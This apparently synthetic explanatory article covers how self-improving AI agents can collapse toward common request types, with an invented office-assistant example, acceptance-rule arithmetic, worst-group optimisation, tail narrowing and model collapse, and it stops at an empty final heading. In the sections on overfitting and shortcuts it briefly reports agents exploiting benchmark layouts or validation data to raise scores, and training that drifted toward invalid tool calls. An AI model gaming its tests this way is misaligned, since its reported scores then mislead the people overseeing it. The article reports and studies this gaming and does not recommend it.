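# Testing self-improving agents across task types so that they do not narrow to the most common requests

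## How an agent improves itself, and what it means for it to collapse

An AI agent is a program in which a language model uses tools to search files, run commands, fill in forms or send messages until it has finished a task. The model's general ability comes from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The harness is the code and instructions that build the model's prompts, call its tools and control its run. *RRSI* (2026), a paper on automated harness design, writes the agent as a pair, A = (π, H), where π is the model and H is the harness. The harness has a large effect on performance. Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, cite a sixfold gap on one benchmark between different harnesses around the same model.

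Most agents stay as their developers shipped them, but a self-improving agent makes lasting changes to itself based on earlier tasks. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) sets three conditions: the change must come from the agent's own experience, it must persist and alter later behaviour, and the system must have some way to start its own learning. A note that the agent saves and rereads next week meets the second condition, while an instruction it follows for only one conversation does not. The survey treats full autonomy as a goal and includes systems in which people still set much of the schedule.

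### The improvement loop

The loop has four steps: run tasks, judge the results, propose an update, and keep or reject it. An update is one lasting change to the agent's weights, memory, skills or harness.

As an agent runs tasks, it produces trajectories, which are step-by-step records of what it saw and did. The tasks may come from a fixed collection or from live use. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a live case, the coding model Composer in the Cursor code editor. Each cycle begins with billions of tokens of user interaction with the current version.

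Judging turns each trajectory into a score. This can be simple for code, because a test suite passes or fails. Office requests seldom come with tests, so the judge has to look at what happened after the agent acted. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) queries a separate judging model several times about each action and what followed it. Each query returns +1, −1 or 0, and the majority result becomes the score. A user repeating a request counts as a sign of dissatisfaction. Small scoring choices can distort the training that follows. Jackson and colleagues at first discarded every example in which Composer had issued an invalid tool call. Training then pushed Composer towards invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because the discarded examples never received a negative reward. The team fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

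The proposal may come from the agent's own model or from a separate, stronger one. In *Meta-Harness*, a coding agent reads the code, scores and trajectories of all earlier candidates and writes a new harness. A typical run evaluates about 60 harnesses over 20 rounds. Shah and Kathrotia (2026) explain in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* that a proposer needs many trajectories at once because a single failed run mixes random slips, such as a mistyped search pattern, with real faults in the harness. A proposer that reacts to one failure tends to add rules against problems that never recur.

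The fourth step applies an acceptance rule, the condition a proposed update must meet for the loop to keep it. Self-Harness, one of the systems Shah and Kathrotia review, keeps an update only if it improves results on the tasks that prompted it and does not worsen them on a second set. Cursor runs each new version of Composer against its test suites to check for significant regressions. If the results are good, it deploys the version, as often as every five hours. Some systems also save variants in an archive so that later rounds can branch from a design other than the current best.

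Gao and colleagues put the whole cycle in one line:

Πⱼ₊₁ = f(Πⱼ, τⱼ, rⱼ)

Here Πⱼ is the agent at task j, τⱼ is its trajectory on that task, rⱼ is the feedback, and f is the rule that turns all three into the next agent. The goal in this formulation is to find an f that maximizes the sum of scores over the sequence of tasks. The sum is not weighted by task type, so a type that arrives twenty times as often as another contributes twenty times as many scores.

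### What an update can change

An agent changes itself most deeply when it updates its weights. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) presents SEAL, in which a model writes its own training data, trains on it, and receives a reward if its performance then improves. An agent can also update its memory, which is easier to inspect. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes ACE, a system that keeps a written playbook of short entries and adds to it in small pieces. Each entry has counters for how often it helped or harmed.

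A skill library stores reusable procedures outside the model. *Skill-V* (2026) attaches to each procedure the conditions under which it applies and its expected behaviour, so that later experience can contradict it. *Selm* (2026) describes a retrieval step that places only a few relevant skills in the prompt for each task, while the loop adds, edits, votes on and deletes entries in the library.

Harness updates rewrite code. In *Meta-Harness*, each candidate is a Python program that controls prompting, retrieval and memory for a model whose weights stay fixed. The last kind of update changes the improver itself. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combines the agent that does the tasks and the agent that proposes changes in one editable program, so an update can change how the system produces later updates. The paper's main experiments still keep the evaluation procedure fixed.

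The target of an update matters for narrowing because it determines how many requests the update can affect. A new skill affects only the requests for which it is retrieved. A lower step limit in the harness applies to every request, and a change to the weights could affect every request too. *RRSI* counts memory and skill files as parts of the harness, which is reasonable for its purpose but obscures this difference.

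### Search, validation and held-out sets

The tasks are divided into three sets. The agent proposes updates based on its results on the search set, and its results on the validation set determine whether each update is kept. The held-out set influences neither step, so only results on that set can show what the agent gained beyond the tasks that shaped it.

Papers use these terms loosely. The basic loop in *RRSI* uses a single "evolve set" both to gather feedback and to pick the winner. Shah and Kathrotia's "held-out validation split" is a validation set in the terms above, because the acceptance rule uses it. Even a properly separate validation set can become less reliable with repeated use. In *VERSE* (2026), another harness optimiser, the proposer receives a short summary after each round that names the validation tasks its last edit fixed or broke. The paper acknowledges that validation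 accuracy can then overstate test accuracy, and it derives a bound on the gap.

The system in *MemoHarness* (2026) chooses its final harness by validation score, and that harness sometimes scores lower on the held-out tasks than the best one seen during the search. Choosing the harness with the highest held-out score would have turned those tasks into a validation set. Recent work on harnesses often searches and reports on overlapping tasks, according to *Mixture of Self-Improving Branches For Agent Harness Optimization* (2026). In *SelfImprove-Bench*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) call a gain self-improvement to the extent that it persists on instances, difficulties and tasks that the agent never met while it was changing, and task fitting to the extent that it is limited to the training instances.

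### Head, tail and an invented office assistant

Separate sets do not guarantee that a test covers every kind of work. To ensure that it does, a tester must sort requests into task types. Requests of the same type need similar skills and tools, and the tester scores them together. The few types that make up most requests are called the head, and the many rare types are called the tail.

Consider an office assistant that handles five task types. The assistant and all its numbers are invented.

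| Task type | Share of requests | Success rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Scheduling meetings | 60% | 90% |
| Drafting routine email | 20% | 80% |
| Summarising documents | 12% | 80% |
| Reconciling spreadsheets | 5% | 60% |
| Rebooking disrupted travel | 3% | 40% |

Meetings and email, which make up 80 percent of the traffic, are clearly the head, and spreadsheets and travel are clearly the tail. Documents could belong to either group because there is no fixed cut-off.

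Two averages describe this assistant. The traffic-weighted mean counts each type in proportion to its share of requests:

(0.60 × 90) + (0.20 × 80) + (0.12 × 80) + (0.05 × 60) + (0.03 × 40) = 83.8 percent

The balanced mean counts each type equally:

(90 + 80 + 80 + 60 + 40) / 5 = 70 percent

Both are correct. The first is the chance that a randomly chosen request succeeds, and the second is the average skill across the kinds of work. Travel contributes only 1.2 of the 83.8 points, so the traffic-weighted mean would barely change if the assistant completely lost its ability to handle travel requests.

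### Three forms of collapse

Collapse is a lasting narrowing in which an agent does well on common requests (the head) while its skill or range of behaviour on rare ones (the tail) shrinks. The word covers three things that need to be measured differently.

The simplest form of collapse is a fall in success on rare task types. Shah and Kathrotia note that a search which keeps improving a single harness often stalls when a fix for one group of tasks causes regressions in another. In the office assistant, a rule that ends a run after a few tool calls might stop pointless loops in meeting requests but also cut off spreadsheet work halfway. If updates are accepted based only on the overall score, this one can pass because the gain on meetings outweighs the loss on spreadsheets. Comparing success rates by task type before and after the update would reveal the loss, provided the test has enough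 spreadsheet tasks.

An agent can also come to apply one procedure to every request. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, found a close relative of this in agents that they trained by reinforcement learning, that is, by rewarding successful runs. Developers often watch such training through entropy, a measure of how varied the model's output is. The authors split the variety of the reasoning into two parts:

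H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z | X)

X is everything the model receives before it reasons, and Z is the reasoning. H(Z | X) measures how much the reasoning varies when the input stays the same. I(X; Z), the mutual information, measures how much the reasoning depends on the input. In what the paper calls template collapse, H(Z | X) stays high while I(X; Z) falls towards zero, so the wording varies from run to run but would fit any request equally well. The paper checks for this by finding which prompt in the batch makes a given piece of reasoning most likely. With 64 prompts, fully templated reasoning would match its own prompt only about 1.6 percent of the time, the rate expected by chance. One of the paper's estimates of mutual information correlated with final task performance at +0.39, compared with −0.11 to −0.14 for the entropy measures. The correlation is moderate, and the paper compares individual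 inputs, not task types, but it does show that varied output is poor evidence of a varied approach.

Written instructions can drift the same way. In the ACE paper, Zhang and colleagues describe a "brevity bias" in systems that repeatedly rewrite prompts. They cite earlier work on generating software tests, in which the rewriting kept producing nearly identical, generic instructions. An office assistant with one generic procedure might keep its score for a while, because the procedure suits meetings.

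In the remaining form, the narrowing happens in the training data that the agent generates for itself. It could start with a filter like the one in SEAL, where Zweiger and colleagues sample several pieces of self-written training data, test the effect of each, and reinforce only those that improved performance. Their experiments cover factual passages and small visual puzzles, not a stream of mixed requests. If the office assistant learned by a similar filter, 1,000 requests would yield 540 successful examples for meetings and 12 for travel. The ratio of meetings to travel would rise from 20 to 1 in requests to 45 to 1 in training data, even before any success rate had fallen. A model that trains on those examples may produce still fewer travel successes in the next round.

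### What does not count as collapse

The ACE paper describes a different fault, which it calls "context collapse". When a language model rewrites its whole memory at every step, it sometimes compresses the text drastically. In one case the memory shrank from 18,282 tokens to 122 in a single step, and accuracy dropped from 66.7 to 57.1 percent, below the 63.7 percent that the agent scored with no memory. Such a loss can remove notes on common tasks as well as rare ones, and it is immediately visible in the overall score.

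Ordinary forgetting is harder to separate from collapse. A model that trains on new material can overwrite what it learned earlier, and *STABLE* (2025) finds that successive SEAL edits do this because SEAL has no gate to reject harmful ones. Forgetting depends on what the agent learned before and what it trained on afterwards, so it can affect a common task type as easily as a rare one. In collapse, the loop accepts damage to rare task types because they hardly count in the score. A single update can cause both, for example by overwriting the assistant's travel skills while improving its scheduling. The distinction still helps in choosing a remedy, since replaying old examples protects rare task types only if the examples include them.

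Finally, specialisation can be deliberate. Wang and colleagues, in *RAGEN-2*, point out that falling entropy may only mean that a model has become more confident at its task. Jackson and colleagues are exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations or types of work. *Mixture of Self-Improving Branches* develops several harness branches on different sets of cases, with a router that sends each request to a suitable branch. A single branch can be bad at most tasks without harming the user, because other branches handle them. Tests for collapse should therefore measure the whole system against the work it is supposed to do. The office assistant's 40 percent success rate at rebooking travel stops mattering if its owner decides that a human agent will do all the rebooking, but a fall from 40 percent is collapse if nobody has made that decision and travel requests keep arriving.

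## Why a test made of common requests lets an agent overfit

An agent overfits when its changes suit the tasks that produced its scores and do not carry over to other tasks it is meant to handle. Suppose the owner of the office assistant scores every proposed update on ordinary requests and keeps any update that raises average success. That average is the traffic-weighted mean, which in general form is

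S = Σₖ pₖsₖ

The share of requests of type k is pₖ, and the success rate on that type is sₖ. An update that changes the success rates by Δsₖ changes the score by Σₖ pₖΔsₖ, and the owner keeps the update whenever that sum is positive.

### How small shares hide large losses

Take an update that adds 4 points on meetings, which make up 60 percent of requests, and removes 25 points on each of the two rarest types, spreadsheets and travel:

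(0.60 × 4) − (0.05 × 25) − (0.03 × 25) = +0.4 points

The traffic-weighted mean rises from 83.8 to 84.2, so the update stays. The balanced mean falls by 9.2 points, from 70 to 60.8.

The ratio between two shares works as an exchange rate. One point on meetings makes up for 12 points on spreadsheets or 20 on travel. Spreadsheets and travel together contribute only 4.2 points to the score, so a rise from 90 to 97 percent on meetings would pay for losing both of them completely. Two more updates of the same kind get there:

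| After round | Meetings | Spreadsheets | Travel | Traffic-weighted mean | Balanced mean |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Start | 90% | 60% | 40% | 83.8% | 70.0% |
| 1 | 94% | 35% | 15% | 84.2% | 60.8% |
| 2 | 98% | 10% | 0% | 84.9% | 53.6% |
| 3 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 85.6% | 52.0% |

Email and documents stay at 80 percent throughout. Every round passes, and the second raises the score by more than the first because by then travel can fall by at most 15 points. These numbers are invented, and how often real updates follow this pattern would have to be measured. The arithmetic shows only that an acceptance rule based on S would accept such updates.

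An average can also hide gains. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), an evaluation of agents on AI research and development, compared agents with and without experience of the same task. One model, Kimi, did better with experience on 17 of 32 tasks and worse on 10, yet its mean change was slightly below zero.

Weighting all task types equally makes a decline on a rare type count for more in the overall score, but the score can still rise despite that decline. Ramesh, Ji and colleagues (2026), who train language models on several kinds of reasoning task at once in *Multi-Task GRPO*, point out that even an equally weighted mean lets strong gains on some tasks compensate for poor performance on others.

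### Rare types that never enter the sample

The calculation above counts each type at its true share, but a real test uses a finite sample. If a type has share p, then n requests drawn at random contain none of it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A sample of 100 requests has a 37 percent chance of missing a type with a 1 percent share, and a 5 percent chance of missing one with a 3 percent share, such as travel. If the sample misses a type, an update can destroy the agent's skill at it without lowering the score.

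When an agent handles many rare types of request, a sample of 100 requests will almost always miss some of them. If ten types each make up 1 percent of requests, the sample will miss between three and four of them on average. A sample needs 299 requests to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one example of a given 1 percent type.

One example is also too few to measure a change in success rate. A sample of 100 contains three travel requests on average. If the assistant's success on travel fell from 40 to 15 percent, the chance of failing all three would rise from 22 to 61 percent. A tester who saw three failures could not tell whether the update had caused them. Choosing the best of many updates adds more noise. If the tester reuses the same 100 requests, a type missing from the first round is missing from every round.

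Live traffic also contains repeated requests. Chatbot Arena is a website where people put questions to two language models and vote for the better answer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examined 197,217 single-turn conversations from the site and found that removing duplicates and near-duplicates shrank the monthly samples by about 20 percent on average. It also found that 7.3 percent of the prompts from December 2024 came back word for word in January. The topics were uneven too. A released set of 33,000 samples had dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none that mentioned Chaucer.

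The same paper tested the effect of training on such traffic by comparing three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model that differed only in their proportion of Arena data. On a test set of Arena prompts, the version with no Arena data beat a reference model 23.5 percent of the time, and the version with 70 percent Arena data beat it 49.9 percent of the time. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the versions with 0, 30 and 70 percent Arena data scored 66.5, 64.4 and 65.9 percent. Because the losses are small and each mixture had only one training run, this is weak evidence of harm, but it is better evidence that a large gain on popular requests can bring no gain elsewhere.

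### Shortcuts that fit the common form

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to more challenging conditions. Suppose most of the assistant's meeting requests involve colleagues in one time zone. A rule to take the first free slot in the user's calendar would succeed most of the time, but it would also book calls in the middle of the night for colleagues abroad. Applied to travel, it might pick the first flight that fits the calendar, whatever the fare conditions. A test made mostly of ordinary meetings rewards the rule and penalizes these errors only lightly.

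*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from a model that detects pneumothorax, air trapped around a lung, in chest X-rays. The usual treatment is a chest drain, which is visible in the image, and 80 percent of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had one. The model's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. The overall AUC of 0.87 matched earlier published results and did not reveal the gap, which a radiologist found by reviewing the model's errors.

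A self-improving agent can write a shortcut into its own code. *Bad Genius* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) separates shortcuts tied to one task from shortcuts that work across a whole benchmark. A shortcut that recognises one question and opens a known document will fail on new questions, but one that exploits the benchmark's layout will keep working on them. In OfficeQA, a benchmark of questions about US Treasury bulletins, 95.2 percent of the lines that state a unit, such as millions, come directly before a table. A rule to look for units just above the table therefore passes a held-out test built from the same documents but may fail on documents with another layout.

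Zhu and colleagues tested how much of a gain depends on such regularities by changing the formatting of task descriptions and the order of fields in tool output for 21 programming tasks, without changing the tasks. A harness produced by an existing optimiser had gained 8.57 points over the starting harness, and this gain fell to 3.81 points after the changes. Their own method searches for such changes during the improvement loop and requires later updates to withstand them. It produced a harness that kept 10.48 points of its 11.43-point gain. With 21 tasks, the first harness's loss of 4.76 points amounts to a single task, so the experiment shows that the effect can occur but gives little evidence of its usual size.

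A held-out set of common requests does not reveal this overfitting either, because a rule that works only for ordinary meetings will also succeed on new requests for ordinary meetings.

Agents do not always overfit when they can. The AI research agents in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) seemed to succeed mostly with simple strategies, which leave little room for memorising a test. But they found tricks specific to the validation data when the researchers gave them access to individual validation examples and told them to maximise the score. Some improvement loops, such as VERSE with its task-by-task validation feedback, come close to those conditions.

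*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) reports no average gain when the search and test tasks do not overlap, and attributes this to task-specific shortcuts. That explanation is plausible, but the lack of gain by itself could also mean that the search found little of value.

### What the test has to hold out

*AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) argues that the more general developers claim an agent is, the more the held-out test set should differ from the training set. The paper sorts 17 agent benchmarks by intended scope and checks whether each holds out what that scope requires.

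| Intended scope of the agent | What the test should hold out | Benchmarks that did |
|---|---|---:|
| One task under fixed conditions | New examples of the same kind | 1 of 1 |
| One task under changing conditions | Examples from changed conditions | 3 of 6 |
| Any task in one domain | Whole tasks | 1 of 8 |
| Tasks across several domains | Whole domains | 0 of 2 |

Only 5 of the 17 benchmarks passed, even though Kapoor and colleagues gave credit for a stated intention to add a suitable held-out set later. Seven had no held-out set and no indication that one would be added. The survey dates from mid-2024, so it does not cover more recent benchmarks.

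Kapoor and colleagues' main example is STeP, an agent that at the time had the highest score on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on copies of real websites. STeP succeeded on 35.8 percent of tasks, over 10 percentage points more than the next agent, partly by using procedures written for specific tasks in the benchmark. For example, to open a user's profile on the copy of Reddit, it added a fixed ending to the web address. This would fail if the site changed its addresses, and it would be useless on a different site. Kapoor and colleagues accept that the design made sense for STeP's developers, who wanted to solve fixed tasks known in advance, but they object to using its score to judge how web agents perform in general.

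A fresh sample of last month's traffic belongs in the top row of the table. It can support the claim that the office assistant handles requests like last month's. A claim about office work in general would need testing on whole task types that no update had learned from. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) comes closer to this. Each of its training batches mixes tasks from five benchmarks in different domains, and the evaluation includes five more benchmarks that the first stage of training never used.

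### Whether traffic weighting is legitimate

There is a serious argument for weighting by traffic. If traffic shares reflect what people need, S is the probability that the next request succeeds. The update in the example makes four more requests in every thousand succeed, and an owner who rejects it to keep the balanced mean from falling gives up those successes.

The balanced mean also depends on how the tester divides requests into types. Splitting meetings into internal, external and recurring ones, each at 90 percent, would raise it from 70 to 75.7 without any change in the assistant, while the traffic-weighted mean would stay at 83.8. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) finds that model rankings on Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, vary substantially between categories of prompt, so any overall ranking depends on which categories it emphasises. Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*,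 address this problem by training a model to produce a separate ranking for each prompt.

The owner may also want a specialist. Kapoor and colleagues write that it depends entirely on an agent's purpose whether it matters that the agent does well at Python but cannot program in any other language.

This defence holds only under assumptions that often fail. One is that all failures are about equally harmful. Suppose a failed spreadsheet or travel request does c times as much harm as a failed meeting request. The update then gains 2.4 on meetings and loses 2.0 × c on the rare types, so it does net harm once c exceeds 1.2. A missed connection is probably well over 1.2 times as harmful as a failed meeting request. The stakes differed far more in the X-ray study, where the model did worse on untreated pneumothorax, which can kill, than on treated cases, which are usually benign. Oakden-Rayner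 and colleagues add that serious diseases tend to be rarer than mild ones, in which case weighting by frequency gives the least weight to the cases that matter most.

The mix of requests also changes. If spreadsheets and travel grew from 8 to about 9.4 percent of requests at the expense of meetings, the update would leave the average unchanged, and with any further growth it would lower the average. Real shifts can be much larger. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Russian prompts went from 1 percent of Chatbot Arena's traffic in April 2023 to 15.7 percent in December 2024.

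A low share can itself be a result of poor service. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, model a system that retrains on data from the users who remain:

λₖ(t+1) = λₖ(t) · ν(Rₖ) + bₖ

Here λₖ is the expected number of users in group k, Rₖ is the group's average loss, ν is the fraction who stay at that level of loss, and bₖ is the number of newcomers. In one of their simulations, two groups start with equal numbers and similar accuracy. Chance fluctuations make the groups unequal, and after 500 rounds one has almost disappeared from the data.

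The office assistant shows how this distorts the shares. If the fraction of users who stay each round equals the success rate, and equal numbers arrive each round wanting help with meetings and with travel, then at success rates of 90 and 40 percent the ratio of meeting users to travel users settles at 6 to 1. After the update, at 94 and 15 percent, it settles at about 14 to 1. An owner who judged need by traffic would conclude that hardly anyone wanted help with travel. Real users do not leave in exact proportion to errors, and office staff may have no other assistant to use, but staff can stop asking this one for things it does badly.

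Finally, an average over requests can differ greatly from an average over people. An employee who splits requests evenly between spreadsheets and travel would see the assistant's success rate fall from 50 to 25 percent after the update. *Anatomy of the Long Tail* (Goel, Broder and colleagues, 2010) examined a month of Yahoo searches by nearly 60 million users. It counted a user as satisfied if a given stock of popular queries covered at least 90 percent of that person's searches. Expanding the stock to cover 96 percent of all searches instead of 95 raised the proportion of satisfied users from 80 to 86 percent. Nearly everyone in the data had some unusual interests, and some people chose mostly unusual items. The paper calculated satisfaction rather than surveying users, but its results show how widely rare needs can be spread among them.

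None of this counts against an owner who has deliberately chosen a scheduling tool and routes everything else to another system.

### Average against worst-group performance

Machine-learning researchers had already found this problem in systems that do not modify themselves. Hashimoto and colleagues proposed minimising the loss of the worst-off group, and linked this to the philosopher John Rawls's principle of maximising the welfare of the worst off. Their method needs no group labels. It minimises the worst-case loss over all distributions of requests within a set distance of the observed one, which in effect gives more weight to examples with high loss.

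Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, warn that guarding against so broad a range can produce overly pessimistic models. They use known groups instead, and minimise

R(θ) = max over groups g of E[loss of model θ on group g]

A weighted average cannot be worse than its worst component, so R is also the highest average loss that any mix of the groups can produce. Likewise, the office assistant's lowest success rate before the update was 40 percent, so it would have succeeded on at least 40 percent of requests under any mix of the five types. After the update, that minimum is 15 percent.

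The gap between average and worst-group accuracy was large in all three datasets. One has pictures of birds against land or water, and only 56 of its 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land. A standard model reached 97.3 percent accuracy on average and 60.0 percent on its worst group. The figures were 94.8 and 41.1 percent for classifying hair colour in celebrity photographs, and 82.5 and 65.7 percent for classifying logical relations between sentences.

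Training for the worst group did not help at first on the celebrity photographs, where worst-group accuracy stayed at 41.1 percent. The network had fitted its training data almost perfectly in every group, so there was hardly any worst-group loss left to reduce. Sagawa and colleagues then added a strong penalty that prevented such a close fit. With the penalty, training for the worst group raised worst-group accuracy to 86.7 percent, compared with 37.8 percent for ordinary training. Average accuracy was 93.5 percent, compared with 95.8 percent for ordinary training. A self-improving agent could have the same problem if its owner checked the weakest task type only on the search set. After many rounds, the agent may do well on those tasks and still fail on new ones of the same type.

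Later work has repeated the pattern and extended the method. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) reports an experiment on income data in which worst-group accuracy was 0.08 with ordinary training and 0.56 with Sagawa and colleagues' approach. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) deals with medical images that lack labels for the relevant groups. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) applies the idea to language models and can group prompts by difficulty during training.

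The clearest evidence that protecting the worst task can lower average accuracy comes from Ramesh and colleagues, who trained a small language model on three kinds of puzzle at three levels of difficulty, for nine tasks in total. With a strong emphasis on the worst task, accuracy on that task ended 16 points above standard training and 6 points above a stronger baseline, but average accuracy fell as the emphasis increased. In a three-task run that considered only the worst task, nearly all the weight went to whichever task was weakest at the time, and an arithmetic puzzle received almost none after the early steps. Their method therefore also takes into account how fast each task is improving. An acceptance rule based only on the office assistant's weakest type, travel, would be just as lopsided, since it would accept an update that added one point on travel even if it took 20 points off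 meetings.

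## How the improvement loop narrows its own experience

An agent can still narrow even when the acceptance rule protects every task type. Most improvement loops build each update from the agent's own successes, which come mostly from tasks it already does well. Each round therefore adds more experience of those tasks than of any others.

### Sampling, filtering and training

Loops that update weights usually repeat three steps. The model attempts every query in a training set K times, a filter keeps only the attempts with a correct answer, and the developer trains the model on those. A query that the model solves with probability s yields K × s correct examples on average.

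With K = 8, a query with s = 0.9 yields 7.2 examples on average, and one with s = 0.1 yields 0.8. If the training set holds 100 queries of each kind, the hard ones make up half of the queries but only a tenth of the 800 examples. All eight attempts at a hard query fail with probability 0.9⁸, or 43 percent, so about 43 of the 100 hard queries contribute no examples in that round. Sixteen attempts per query would cut that number to about 19, but the easy queries would still yield nine times as many examples as the hard ones.

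The next round depends on how training on this mixture changes the success rate on hard queries. Halving that rate would double the ratio of easy to hard successes, whereas perfect success on easy queries would raise the ratio only to 10 to 1. Experiments are needed to determine whether real models get that much worse on hard queries.

Guo, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *Counteracting Matthew Effect in Self-Improvement of LVLMs through Head-Tail Re-balancing*, ran five rounds of this loop on two models that answer mathematical questions about images. The original data covered five levels of difficulty fairly evenly, but in the examples that one model, Qwen2-VL, generated for itself, the easiest level made up 51.1 percent and the hardest had almost disappeared. From round to round, queries that the model always solved made up more of the training data, and queries that it solved in one attempt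 out of four made up less. Guo and colleagues call this the Matthew effect, the sociologist Robert Merton's term for the rich getting richer. Each round restarted training from the original weights, so only the examples could carry the narrowing from one round to the next.

The length of the solutions also changed. In the first round, the model wrote longer responses to harder problems. By the fifth, its responses to the hardest problems had shrunk by 56.5 percent to 136 tokens and were the shortest of all, while its responses to the easiest had stayed the same length. Some of its responses had fewer than ten tokens and gave an answer without reasoning. Short answers are not necessarily bad, but removing examples without reasoning raised the average score from 42.9 to 44.2 in a variant of the loop where the model corrected its own mistakes.

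With K = 8, the loop still raised Qwen2-VL's average score on three test sets from 31.2 to 41.0. The gains came early and then levelled off. The model with K = 16 led the one with K = 4 by 3.89 points after the first round but was 0.39 points behind it after the fifth. An agent's experience can narrow while its skill is still rising, so a lopsided training set is a warning sign of collapse but does not prove that it has happened.

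### Four ways to rebalance the examples

Guo and colleagues tested four changes to the loop. The table shows three of them applied to the queries with success rates of 0.9 and 0.1. The last column gives the range of changes in the final average score relative to the plain loop, across both models at K = 8 and K = 16.

| Method | What it does | Examples per easy query | Examples per hard query | Change in score (points) |
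|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain loop | Keeps every correct attempt | 7.2 | 0.8 | – |
| Threshold clipping | Keeps at most four correct attempts per query | 4.0 | 0.8 | −1.7 to +1.1 |
| Repeat-based padding | Repeats correct attempts until each solved query has eight | 8.0 | 4.6 | +0.9 to +2.3 |
| Adaptive-weighted resampling | Makes one new attempt for each failed one | 7.9 | 1.5 | −0.5 to +1.5 |
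| Guided resampling | Restarts from points partway through a correct solution | varies | varies | +0.4 to +2.6 |

Adaptive-weighted resampling does not strongly favour hard queries. They receive more new attempts because they fail more often, but those attempts usually fail too. A query receives K(1 − s) new attempts on average, and a fraction s of them succeed, which gives Ks(1 − s) new examples, or 0.72 for both queries in the table. Guo and colleagues likewise found that this method added little material at the hardest level.

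Padding changed the mixture most. For Qwen2-VL with K = 16, it reduced the easiest level from 51.1 to 24.8 percent of the examples and raised the hardest from 1.5 to 6.6 percent. But padding only repeats existing solutions, so it can't add queries that the model never solved. Guided resampling can't add them either, because it starts from a correct solution. Neither method would bring back the 43 dropouts in the example.

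The paper's headline gain of 3.86 points matches the average gain of the best method in each setting on questions from the same source as the training data. Over all three test sets, the corresponding figure is about 2.3 points, and even that is somewhat inflated because it relies on choosing the best method after seeing the results. Padding and guided resampling beat the plain loop in all four settings, which is better evidence than the size of any one gain.

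### Tail narrowing and model collapse

Several of the same researchers had described the problem a year earlier in text-only models. In *Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling*, Ding, Xi and colleagues (2024) ran the loop with four language models on mathematical problems. With only one or two attempts per query, three of the models performed worse than they had after training on the original worked solutions. With more attempts, progress stopped after the third round. The self-generated examples were easier, shorter and more predictable than the originals, and the researchers call this gradual loss of difficult material "tail narrowing".

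Ding and colleagues' most useful experiment added a reference solution for every query the model had failed to solve. This improved performance across the models and numbers of samples they tried, which suggests that the lack of these queries had limited the models, although the reference solutions also gave them information they could not have produced themselves. The researchers then developed hints for the failed queries: the correct answer, a full solution, its first few steps, or comments from a stronger model. Hints can bring back even a query the model had never solved. For something like the office assistant, however, nobody has written reference solutions for most requests.

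Both papers draw on research into model collapse, the loss of quality and variety in models that train on the output of earlier models. A finite sample of a model's output misses some rare outcomes, so the next model gives them a lower probability, and the next sample misses more of them. According to *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026), early work showed that this process erodes the tails of a distribution and drives discrete systems towards absorbing states, which they cannot leave. For example, an outcome with no examples left cannot return unless new data arrive from outside.

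Selecting the most probable outputs speeds up this narrowing. Ding and colleagues illustrate the effect with a bell curve of variance σ² and a biased sampler that draws from it as if the variance were λσ², with λ between 0 and 1. If this happens in every round, the variance after t rounds is λᵗσ². With λ = 0.8, only 33 percent of the variance remains after five rounds. An outcome that was originally three standard deviations from the mean is then more than five of the new, smaller standard deviations away, and a sample of ordinary size will almost never include it.

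Researchers disagree about whether keeping real data prevents collapse. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), test error grows with every round if new output replaces the old data, but soon levels off if real and synthetic data accumulate together. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) argues that collapse generally persists in mixed data unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. In that analysis, according to a survey passage in *Context Collapse* (2026), even 0.1 percent of synthetic data can halt further gains.

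Much of the disagreement comes from how each side defines collapse. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* addresses error that grows without limit. *Strong Model Collapse* compares mixed data with the same amount of purely real data, so an error that levels off can still count as collapse if it stays higher than it would have been with real data alone. Both results can hold. *Position* (2025), a paper on the meaning of the term, adds that some earlier conditions on the share of real data were sufficient for stability but not necessary, so failing to meet them does not make collapse inevitable. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) summarizes stability as depending on how good the first model is, how much real data remains and how the size of the training set changes.

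A self-improving agent is better off than a model that trains on unfiltered output, because its requests come from people and a reliable check on correctness brings in outside information every round. But the check also biases the training data, because it removes more hard material than easy. Keeping earlier experience still seems sensible. When Guo and colleagues trained one model on 40 attempts per query collected over five rounds, it averaged 49.7 points, compared with 48.1 for 40 attempts drawn all at once.

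Real data also only preserve the mix of tasks that users requested. If the office assistant's owner mixes last year's requests into every update, about 3 percent of that material will be about travel. This keeps travel's share from falling to zero, but the assistant still gets less practice with travel than with meetings.

### From difficulty to frequency

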